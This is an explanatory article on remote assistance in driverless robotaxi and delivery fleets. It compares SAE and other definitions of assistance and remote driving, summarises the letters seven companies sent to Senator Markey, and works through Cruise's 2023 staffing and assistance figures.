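# Remote assistance in driverless robotaxi and delivery fleets

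## What remote assistance is and how it differs from remote driving

In remote assistance, a person in an operations centre gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it needs help, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. Companies that run robotaxis, driverless trucks and delivery vehicles keep remote assistants on duty. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle over a wireless link.

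*Fleet response* (2024), an account by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo of its own operations, describes a car approaching an unusual pattern of traffic cones at a construction site. The software cannot determine which lane the cones close. Suppose the car stops and sends the operations centre a message asking which lane is closed. A person there looks at the camera images and answers, and the car plans its own way past the cones. Such a message is called a request, and "asking" means only sending one.

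The standard terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. A car's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the entire dynamic driving task for a sustained period. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres, and using the horn and lights, but not strategic choices such as the destination. The system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers built it for, such as certain streets, weather or hours of the day.

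A Level 4 system, the kind Waymo says it runs, performs the dynamic driving task within its domain and handles its own failures there, with no expectation that a person will step in. When the trip cannot or should not continue, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Under J3016, the vehicle may pull off the road or stop in its lane, so it can meet the definition while blocking a street.

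### The SAE definitions

SAE International defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a person elsewhere to a vehicle in driverless operation. It is meant to let the trip continue when the automated driving system (ADS) "encounters a situation it cannot manage". In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant may give the ADS a new goal or task, but the ADS performs the complete dynamic driving task before, during and after the help.

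In remote driving, a remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, or performs the fallback when something fails. The driver can override the ADS on steering and speed. J3016 adds that remote driving is not driving automation.

Whether a vehicle relies on remote driving or remote assistance can change its level of automation. In the interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), committee chair Barbara Wendling describes a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations centre steers it around the car with a joystick, that is remote driving, and Wendling puts the vehicle at Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4. The standard itself is less strict.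 It gives the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus, parks itself and then returns to its yard under a remote driver. A vehicle can therefore be driven remotely at times and still be Level 4, as long as it could have made itself safe without help.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating remote assistance from remote driving by what the vehicle does with the human input. It splits driving software into three stages: sense (detecting what is around the car), plan (deciding what to do, which path to take and how fast to go) and act (using controllers to operate the steering, throttle and brakes). Input that enters at the sense or plan stage would count as assistance, while input that goes straight to the act stage would count as driving.

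Under this rule, the operator's equipment does not determine whether they are assisting or driving. If an operator turns a steering wheel to show that a car should go round an object, and the software interprets the gesture only as "treat this as an obstacle", the operator has assisted. The rule is clear, but it depends on the vehicle's internal architecture, so somebody watching from the pavement, or even from behind the operator's chair, could not apply it.

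### From a yes or no to the steering wheel

Companies differ in how much they let a remote person do. Four acts mark out the range.

The smallest form of assistance is answering a yes-or-no question. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an example from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who replied "No". That answer let the car drive past the bus, although the law required it to stay stopped. Nobody was hurt.

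The next form of assistance is approving a plan that the vehicle proposes. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, works largely this way. The company told US senator Edward Markey in a letter that its assistants suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes, when those choices may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. The ADS must still validate whatever the assistant sends, and it can adjust, delay or reject it.

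A person can also draw a path. Waymo's assistants may propose one in the most complex scenes, and the car then evaluates it. Engineers have worked out several versions of this act, which *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) compares:

- In waypoint guidance the person marks a series of points, software fits a path to them, and the vehicle plans its own motion along that path. It can depart from the points somewhat if its sensors find something in the way.
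- In trajectory guidance the person takes over perception and planning altogether and specifies the whole trajectory. This one sits awkwardly on the line. If the vehicle's controller merely follows what it receives, the rule from Shi and colleagues would seem to make it remote driving, though nobody has touched a wheel.

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) favors a third design, collaborative planning, in which the person works directly with the vehicle's own planner. This design requires less mental effort from the person and tolerates human mistakes and unstable networks better, but it is closely tied to one company's software.

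At some companies, remote staff can also steer the vehicle. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* counts a person as an operator once they perform at least one continuous control loop, such as keeping the vehicle in its lane. When the person is remote, that loop runs over the network many times a second, so delay matters more than it does when they answer a vehicle's question about traffic cones. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. By contrast, Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the trucking company Aurora built its system so that remote driving is impossible.

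Advice can also be risky, so this range is not a scale of danger. Telling a car to drive over a bag, for example, is only advice by SAE's definition, but Shi and colleagues point out that such advice may lead the system to ignore an object it has detected, which can weaken its ability to avoid a collision. When advice takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain, they would require the assistant to keep watching until the vehicle is back inside.

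The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote driving to include monitoring the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. A person who watches one car all day, ready to press a stop button, is therefore a remote driver under this definition, even if they never press it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a different role for the company's assistants, who respond to requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

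### The other people behind a fleet

Remote assistants are a small part of the staff a driverless fleet needs. J3016 lists the rest of the work under "fleet operations". Dispatchers put vehicles into service and assign their destinations. Dispatching is separate from remote assistance, even when one person does both, because it concerns the trip and not the driving. Customer support agents talk to riders, who may have left a phone on the seat or want to know why the car has stopped. Roadside crews go to vehicles that cannot free themselves and drive them away manually. Cleaners and mechanics at the depots get the cars ready for the next day.

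Some of Waymo's remote assistants belong to its Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and coordinates with emergency services. Only that team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Staffing figures depend on which of these jobs they include. In February 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment for 3,000 vehicles. That figure includes the Event Response Team but excludes off-shift assistants and all other workers, such as roadside crews and cleaners. The ratio of all operations workers to vehicles would be far higher and would measure something different. Confusion between the two measures also affected the 2023 argument about Cruise's figures.

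### The autonomy boundary

The autonomy boundary separates the situations a vehicle handles alone from those in which it asks a person for help. It differs from the edge of the operational design domain because designers fix the domain in advance, while the software determines the autonomy boundary moment by moment on the road. In one of SAE's examples of remote assistance, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain and cannot get past without help.

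A vehicle may also request help before it reaches the limit of its ability. SAE's definition suggests otherwise, since it refers to situations the system "cannot manage". AVSC (2023), a best-practice guide from an industry consortium, likewise ties requests to circumstances that exceed what the system was designed to handle. Waymo's description is looser. A car that has asked for help keeps working on the problem while it waits, and the scene may clear in the meantime. Waymo writes that its software resolves the vast majority of such situations without assistance. If that includes cases where a request has already gone out, many requests come from cars that would have managed anyway. Waymo's engineers would then have set the cars to ask for help some way short of the limit of what they can do.

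Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, thinks the companies' language hides this dependence. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) objects that a car is not really in autonomous mode while it is phoning a friend. Under J3016, this is strictly wrong, since the ADS performs the whole driving task even with help. The objection is harder to dismiss as a point about independence, because a trip that cannot continue until somebody answers depends on that person, whatever level the standard assigns.

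One mistake a vehicle can make is requesting remote assistance it doesn't need. This takes up staff time, delays the rider and may leave the car standing in traffic. The person who responds could also give a bad answer. But some requests look unnecessary only in hindsight. A car that cannot distinguish an empty bag from a solid object should request help, even if any human driver would have driven over the bag.

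The opposite error is to keep driving when the car should have asked for help. This may have happened on 5 November 2026, when three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called such incursions an imminent hazard and barred the cars from freeways, while Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Kelety does not say whether any of the three cars sent a request. Someone watching from the roadside could not tell whether a car had never asked or, like the one in Austin, had asked and got a bad answer.

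Setting the software to request help at a lower level of uncertainty reduces missed requests but increases needless ones. Only a system that estimates its own uncertainty more accurately can reduce both. The company's logs record needless requests, but a missed request may leave no trace unless something goes wrong on the road.

Driverless fleets hand hard cases to people in public, whereas many other machines do so inside a factory or a company's own software, where outsiders can't see it. Riders, police officers and the drivers behind can see a stopped car, and California's utilities regulator collects counts of stops under its own reporting rules. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses those filings to report 161,824 remote assistance stops for Waymo in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The public record is still incomplete,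 because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their staff step in, and a count of stops does not show what help the car requested or whether it needed any.

### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) and has 13 operating areas across the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Much of the traffic is in California, where Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to Hubbard. After the California ban in November, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them,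 but its cars kept running on city streets.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and once Waymo's main American rival, lost its California driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved the technical staff to its own driver-assistance work.

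## What companies say happens when a vehicle asks for help

On 3 February 2026 Senator Markey sent seven American companies questions about their remote assistants. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, all replied by letter between 17 February and 26 March. The letters are probably the fullest public description of how companies intend to handle a vehicle's request for help, but they come from interested parties. Two of the signatories are senior company lawyers, four work in policy or government relations, and only Waymo's Ryan McNamara runs operations.

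The companies mostly describe how they designed their systems. A company can truthfully write that it designed its vehicle to reject unsafe advice without revealing how often the vehicle has had to do so, or whether it ever failed. All seven declined to disclose how often their vehicles receive assistance, so the numbers they did give concern delays, shifts and training.

### One request at Waymo

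Waymo gives the most detailed account. In a video from its 2024 explainer, a Waymo car needs to get back onto the road, and a remote assistant suggests a route.

According to Waymo's letter, the ADS sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context may help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". Waymo wrote in the explainer, as quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*, that the car initiates requests in the most ambiguous situations "to optimize the driving path". Other requests are for simple checks unrelated to driving, such as whether the car is occupied or clean. A raw count that combined these with requests about the driving path would therefore be hard to interpret.

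Software then sends the request to an available assistant from a common pool who is certified for that kind of task. Assistants' accounts open only the tools that match their certificates, and assistants have no access to the system that enforces this. If a whole operations centre goes down, the software reassigns its work to another centre.

The car keeps control while it waits and usually resolves the question before anyone replies. Motional describes a more cautious sequence, in which the vehicle stops safely and then sends its request with a proposed plan. Waymo does not say that its cars always stop. It says the average time from request to answer, including the assistant's time looking at the scene, is "a matter of seconds". Markey also asked for the worst-case time, but Waymo did not give it.

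The assistant reviews the scene and enters an answer, which may be a single fact or, in a hard case, a path. In the video, the assistant enters a path, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room. The assistant then proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. Waymo writes that in every software release cycle it validates the car's ability to refuse unsafe paths.

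When the car proceeds, the assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request from any vehicle. The interaction typically lasts seconds. Waymo does not discuss the fact that the assistant may therefore never see how the advice turned out. Any learning from mistakes has to come from the logs and the supervisors who sample them.

### Seven designs compared

The table sets out what each company told Markey in the letters.

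| Company | Who starts contact | What the assistant may do | Can the vehicle reject the input? | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | The truck | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | Yes | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | The vehicle proposes a choice, though the company also writes that its team "initiates sessions" | Approve or suggest driving choices | Yes, and it can adjust or delay them | No procedure given; the system blocks expired commands |
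| Motional | The vehicle, usually when stationary or very slow | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop near an emergency scene | Yes | The vehicle moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | The vehicle | Give "limited, structured input" | Yes | The vehicle comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | The vehicle or a rider | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forward or back, reboot systems and, as a last resort, drive | Not stated for advice; the ADS must grant direct control | No procedure given; the car checks the connection before it accepts commands |
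| Waymo | The vehicle | Answer questions, suggest paths and, in one rare case, prompt a 2 mph move | Yes | The car drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | The vehicle, though staff also monitor the fleet | Assess the scene, approve or suggest a route | Yes | The vehicle can pull over by itself |

Tesla is the clear exception in letting remote assistants drive. It told Markey that they may take direct control only after every other intervention has failed. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less (elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says only from a standstill), and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or Tesla employee to reach it.

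Aurora argues against remote driving. Interiano points out that if a truck has no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, an attacker cannot use one. The drawback is that Aurora's trucks may stay stuck for longer, while Tesla has to defend a channel through which somebody can drive its cars. Which drawback is more serious would depend on how often vehicles get stuck in dangerous places, and neither company gives that figure.

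Waymo has a tool that is close to the line between remote assistance and remote driving. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team could prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that nobody had ever used the tool outside training. Waymo does not call this remote driving, and the ADS may still be steering in some sense. But picking a steering angle and telling the car to move is very similar to Tesla's "nudge". Under the rule from Shi and colleagues, the label would depend on which part of the software receives the command.

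Zoox's letter contains another borderline case. The company writes that its assistants, whom it calls TeleGuidance tacticians, monitor the robotaxis but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Waymo says its assistants do no monitoring. Zoox's account can be compared with the conditions of a federal exemption. In August 2025 the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), exempted Zoox's cars from some safety standards for a demonstration programme. One condition NHTSA (2025) set was that Zoox could run the cars only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive "at all times" and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over.

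That is a more active job than answering requests, and it might count as remote driving under BSI's broader British definition. The same document allows actual remote driving for short recovery and repositioning moves. Zoox calls this "Rovebot operation," and field staff sent to the vehicle seem to do it. Zoox's statement that tacticians do not "tele-drive" can therefore be accurate even though the company has a remote driving mode. Zoox's letter mentions the exemption but not the stopping duty or Rovebot.

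The exemption expired on 4 August 2026. By then Zoox had federal approval for a paid service (*Amazon's Zoox Receives First U.S. Approval for Paid Robotaxi Service*, 2026).

"Guidance" can also have a broad meaning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty Zoox car that drove into a smoke-covered fire scene on 20 June 2026, braked hard and stopped. It then reversed "under a teleguidance tactician's guidance". The ADS presumably operated the controls, but the decision to back out seems to have involved the tactician at least as much as the car.

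### What the vehicle can check

The companies rely heavily on the vehicle's ability to reject advice. Markey's office reported that all of them gave an assurance of this kind, although in its letter Tesla promised only that remote actions stay inside a "validated safety envelope" of speed limits and system checks. Zoox gave the strongest assurance, writing that even if a tactician were looking at stale images, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

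The ADS probably cannot recognise bad advice of every kind. If a car asks for a path around a fallen branch, its sensors can check the proposed path for cyclists, kerbs and parked cars, and the ADS can wait or refuse, as it did in Waymo's video. If the car asks whether a person standing in the road is directing traffic, it has little information with which to detect a wrong answer, because it sent the request after failing to work this out itself. It will probably still brake for anything directly in front of it, which makes some crashes less likely, but it may do something illegal or dangerous. The Waymo car in Austin asked a similar question about a school bus and acted on the wrong answer. In conference slides, Koopman (2026) cites school buses as an apparent exception to the claim that the computer rejects bad advice.

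In a longer essay, Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists other tasks that an assistant might perform, depending on the company. They include:

- reading an unusual traffic signal
- interpreting the hand gestures of someone directing traffic
- judging whether a shape is a person or an optical effect
- deciding when a car may break a normal traffic rule to get past an obstruction
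- deciding whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian

Koopman considers these driving decisions, whatever equipment the person uses, because a mistake can hurt someone. Companies would reply that the ADS still carries out the manoeuvre and avoids collisions. That reply is fairly convincing for the traffic rule but much less so for the shape that might be a person, because there the assistant is helping to decide what the car should avoid hitting.

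Zoox's own safety analysis is consistent with Koopman's argument. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company published its safety case framework, which explains how it decides that its robotaxi is safe enough, in the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. In the framework, Zoox (2026) estimates how many miles its fleet would drive per collision, injury and death, and it includes both human error and faulty tools in TeleGuidance among the contributors to that risk. Zoox evidently does not assume that the car catches every dangerous piece of advice, because tacticians' mistakes would then add nothing to the total.

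The framework also describes software, separate from the main driving system, that uses its own perception to check the planned trajectory for collisions. This should catch some bad paths, including ones a person suggested, but it may not catch a wrong answer about a flashing sign. Zoox says it uses its hazard analysis to design the tacticians' screens and to write the scenarios it tests them on, but it gives no error rate for the people or the tools.

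### Why delay matters less for advice than for steering

 Five of the seven companies gave Markey's office figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant. Aurora described only what its trucks do when nobody answers, and Tesla skipped the question. The figures come partly from the letters and partly from follow-up exchanges that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports. All are one-way times:

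- May Mobility: 100 to 140 milliseconds in general, 500 at worst
- Waymo: a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad
- Nuro: 200 milliseconds
- Motional: 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant, 80 in the other direction
- Zoox: 333 milliseconds at worst

These are not quite comparable, since a median, a usual range and a worst case describe different things.

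Such delays are serious for a remote driver. A car at 30 mph covers about 13.4 metres a second. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the driver sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and the steering command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. The car travels 6.7 metres in that time, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts, and the same lag affects every later correction. At 10 mph, Tesla's cap, the 6.7 metres would fall to 2.2, and at 2 mph to less than half a metre. This is presumably one reason the companies that allow remote driving keep it slow.

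An assistant sends only one message, so the network delay occurs only once per exchange. If an exchange takes five seconds, nearly all of it spent looking at the scene and choosing a reply, routing it to the Philippines instead of Arizona adds about 200 milliseconds for the round trip, or 4 per cent. Waymo says it does not design requests to help with real-time collision avoidance, and Zoox writes that its tacticians need not respond in real time to prevent a crash.

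Markey's office is not persuaded and argues that a car in sudden danger may need guidance within tenths of a second, though it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. If the companies describe their systems correctly, the assistant's decision time matters more than the signal delay, because the scene can change far more in the several seconds an assistant takes to decide than in the fraction of a second the signal takes to travel. A traffic light may turn, or an officer may wave the other lane through. The useful safeguards are therefore those that guard against outdated answers, such as May Mobility's block on expired commands and the fresh check that Motional's ADS makes when it carries out a manoeuvre.

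The office's stronger point is that most of the companies say a vehicle will pull over or stop if the link fails, which assumes that it can do so safely without help. Waymo writes that its car is designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed the crash, even though the alert should reach an assistant in about 100 milliseconds. That is usually sensible, but the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had also sent a crash alert and, as Koopman notes, began to pull over without waiting for a reply.

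### Training, licences and the staff in the Philippines

All seven companies train their assistants, but their requirements differ considerably. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, closed-course practice and supervised work. May Mobility begins with a boot camp of several days and simulator tests, then lets trainees assist live vehicles under supervision, first on private roads and later on public ones. Waymo certifies people for one type of request at a time, partly using playbacks of real events. They must recertify every six months, and anyone who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification until they retrain.

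Working hours vary even more. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, by day or by night. May Mobility's work seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes and half an hour for lunch. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours in their seats. The companies offer no evidence on whether these patterns affect the quality of the assistants' answers.

Waymo and Motional measure both how quickly and how well their assistants handle requests. Koopman's essay describes how this could lead a tired, badly paid assistant, with a timer running down, to press "proceed" to avoid a reprimand. Nothing in the letters suggests that any of the seven companies works like this now. Still, grading speed gives assistants some reason to hurry, and Waymo does not say how it weighs speed against correctness.

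The companies wrote before the first industry guide to training, qualifying and assessing remote assistance staff came out in August 2026. That guide is the industry consortium's *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (AVSC, 2026).

The sharpest public dispute is over where assistants work. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, through vendors that Waymo supervises. Markey objects that greater distance makes delays and dropped connections more likely, that foreign laws may govern the data and the security of the operation, and that the staff hold Philippine driving licences and so have not passed an American test on the rules of the road. The Star reported that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, also asked the Transportation Department to investigate, citing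 road safety, situational awareness and national security.

Waymo says that a signal's route through the network affects latency much more than distance does. Its two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Distance may matter little within the United States, but Markey's office is right that Waymo's own median latency is two-thirds higher from abroad. The arithmetic above suggests that this gap probably makes little difference to advice.

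On security, Waymo cites encrypted connections, devices it manages itself and the audit described below, none of which directly addresses the concern about foreign law.

Waymo replies that every assistant in the Philippines must keep a valid local driving licence and a clean driving record, pass drug tests and speak English to an upper-intermediate standard. They also receive training on the road rules of the places where the cars drive, and do not handle collisions or other complex emergencies. The other six companies require American licences, except for a few people at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability. A licence from either country is a fairly weak test for this work, because it shows only that someone once learned the rules and could control a car, whereas an assistant has to interpret an unusual scene from camera images within seconds. The assistant who gave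 the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented that mistake.

Koopman gives what seems a stronger reason to care about where remote assistants work, which is whether the law can reach them. If an assistant's careless answer gets someone killed, a court may find it very difficult to question or punish a worker in another country whose employer told them they had no responsibility for safety. Koopman wants states to require remote staff to work in a specified jurisdiction, such as the state where the vehicles run, and to make the manufacturer primarily responsible for what the vehicle does. A same-state rule would rule out the Philippine centres, but it would also stop a Waymo assistant in Michigan from helping a car in Texas and an Aurora assistant in Pittsburgh from helping a truck there.

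### The industry standard and the audit

Several companies answer doubts about their remote assistance by citing AVSC's best-practice guide to setting up such systems, published in November 2023. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains the guide's three steps: the vehicle collects data, a trigger prompts it to request help, and the assistant responds. In the guide's main example, construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The vehicle sends its sensor data, the assistant confirms that the shoulder is acceptable, and the vehicle follows the markings around the works.

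The guide treats remote assistance as "non-safety critical", with the vehicle fully responsible for safety and the assistant not expected to notice a danger and step in. Koopman, whom AutoVision News interviewed, called the document useful and sensibly concluded from it that frequent requests may raise a company's costs, but the safety problem is a vehicle that is "driving confused without realizing it" and fails to call. In his essay, he disputes the premise that remote assistance is not safety critical, arguing that assistants' answers can and do affect safety.

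The guide has limits as a yardstick. SAE Update (2024) reports that AVSC publishes a best practice only when all its members agree, so no member had to accept a rule it opposed, and Aurora says it "led the charge" for these definitions. Much of the guide is also advisory: its triggers are examples, its list of data is open-ended, and its points on training are suggestions. It may become more influential. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one proposal would cite it in United Nations guidance on automated driving, while noting that the field is still developing.

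Waymo's strongest outside evidence is an audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, which concluded that Waymo's remote assistance policies and practices follow the AVSC guide. Waymo (2025) announced the audit in November 2025. The auditors reviewed training and how staff applied the policies, and spent several days watching operations. Waymo's letter to Markey adds that they visited "a Remote Assistance facility", which suggests they saw only one of its four sites. According to the letter, the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

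The audit has some value because people from outside the company saw the work and would probably have noticed if assistants were steering the cars remotely. But Waymo mentions no test of whether assistants' answers were right, no measurement of how often cars sent requests or rejected advice, and no review of what happened on the road afterwards. The Austin mistake came about two months after the announcement, but it does not show that the audit was wrong, because a programme can follow its procedures and still produce a bad answer.

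Markey also asked the companies to describe any crash, disengagement or near-miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Only Motional answered directly, writing that it had had no such crash or near-miss. Aurora repeated that its assistants do not operate the trucks. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to their federal crash reports. May Mobility and Waymo treated the details as confidential. Waymo's letter, dated five weeks after the school bus incident, does not mention it.

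The companies hold records that could settle some of these questions. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a vehicle. May Mobility records its assistants' screens for the whole shift, although it does not keep the raw data it streams to them once a session ends. But Waymo said in a filing with California's utilities regulator that determining in every case whether the car needed the help it got would require an expert to review each stop manually.

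## The staffing and assistance figures from Cruise in 2023

Under pressure after a newspaper printed numbers from inside the company, Cruise disclosed in November 2023 how often its cars requested help, what share of the time that help took up, and how many cars each remote assistant covered. Seven other companies later refused to tell Senator Markey how often their cars requested help. Several critics concluded that people were all but driving Cruise's cars. The staffing numbers do not support that conclusion, but they also do not show how much the cars needed the help they got.

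### How the figures came out

By then Cruise had lost its California permits after the 2 October collision and had parked its driverless fleet. According to two employees, whose account the technology site Slashdot reproduced, chief executive Kyle Vogt admitted at a company meeting that Cruise had lost the public's trust and said it planned to regain it by being more transparent.

On 3 November 2023 The New York Times reported, in *G.M.’s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race*, that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and a "vast operations staff" of 1.5 workers per vehicle. Two people familiar with the operation said the workers stepped in to help every 2.5 to 5 miles. The article also reported that they frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car" after it signalled a problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2024) quotes this passage, which started the dispute.

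Vogt replied over the weekend on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time on average, in complex urban environments. He said the newspaper's mileage figure counted how often a car started a session. Cars often did this before they were certain they needed help, and many solved the problem before a person looked. Many other sessions were requests for confirmation that took seconds. Some took longer because the assistant had to guide the car through a tricky situation.

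Vogt wrote that Cruise kept more assistants than its small fleet needed so that it could handle local bursts of requests. He believed the 1.5 figure also included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars.

On the Monday, CNBC asked Cruise for details, and Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes its report at length. A spokesperson said that a session began roughly every four to five miles, not every 2.5. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and the assistants answered more than 98 per cent of sessions within three seconds. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes more of the statement, which said that assistants provided "wayfinding intel" without controlling the car and trained for two weeks before starting. Vogt resigned about two weeks later (Fortune,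 2023).

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 workers per vehicle | The New York Times | Operations staff of several kinds, if Vogt is right |
| Help every 2.5 to 5 miles | Two unnamed people, in The New York Times | Sessions that cars started, according to Vogt |
| 2 to 4 per cent of the time | Vogt, on Hacker News | Share of driverless time with a session open |
| A session every 4 to 5 miles | Cruise, to CNBC | Sessions across the driverless fleet, whether or not a person helped |
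| One assistant per 15 to 20 vehicles | Cruise, to CNBC | Remote assistants during driverless operations, presumably those on duty |
| More than 98 per cent within 3 seconds | Cruise, to CNBC | Time until somebody answered, not the length of the session |

Cruise's "sessions" were really requests for assistance. Each began when the car sent a request and could end without anyone having helped.

The company's figure of four to five miles is at the better end of the newspaper's range. The 2.5-mile figure might have come from busier districts or from an earlier month with worse software, but neither Vogt nor the spokesperson explained it.

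### Whether the figures can all be true

Nobody gave the average length of a session, but we can estimate it from the other figures if we assume an average speed. We assume the cars averaged 12 mph, including time spent at lights and waiting for riders. This is a guess, but a reasonable one for city traffic, since Cruise (2022) proposed a top speed of 35 mph when it asked California's utilities regulator to let it expand its service. We also assume that a session began every 4.5 miles, the middle of Cruise's range, and that the time and mileage figures describe the same cars over the same period.

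At 12 mph, a car covers 4.5 miles in 1,350 seconds. The average session lasted 2 to 4 per cent of that time, or 27 to 54 seconds. At 8 mph the range would be roughly 40 to 80 seconds, and at 16 mph roughly 20 to 40.

An average of that size fits Vogt's description of many very short sessions and some long ones. For instance, if half of all sessions lasted five seconds, the other half would have to average between about 50 and 105 seconds, which seems about right for looking at an unfamiliar scene and guiding a car through it.

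If each assistant dealt with one car at a time and every session occupied an assistant for its full length, 15 cars that each needed help 2 per cent of the time would keep one assistant busy 30 per cent of the time. Twenty cars at 4 per cent would keep one busy 80 per cent of the time. Each car would start about 2.7 sessions an hour, so an assistant with 15 to 20 cars would receive 40 to 53 an hour, or one every 68 to 90 seconds.

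The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the claim about three-second answers. A lone assistant who was busy 80 per cent of the time would be unavailable when most requests arrived. Sharing requests among a pool of assistants helps a lot, but by standard queueing formulas even a pool of 20 people that busy would miss the 98 per cent target by a wide margin. The real load was therefore probably lower, perhaps because the cars needed help closer to 2 per cent of the time or because, as Vogt said, many sessions took up nobody's attention.

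His remark about cars that solved the problem first also needs some care. If somebody answered nearly every session within three seconds, a car had very little time in which to finish before a person looked. Either those cars cleared up their doubts almost at once, or "answered" meant only that an assistant had connected and not yet taken in the scene. The second seems more likely to me—

a click takes a second, and reading a street scene takes longer.

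A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. Cruise had asked the regulator for permission to run 24 hours a day, seven days a week, so continuous staffing is a fair assumption. If each seat covered 15 to 20 vehicles, Cruise needed to employ 0.21 to 0.28 assistants per vehicle. Holidays, breaks and training would raise that figure, while a smaller fleet at night would lower it.

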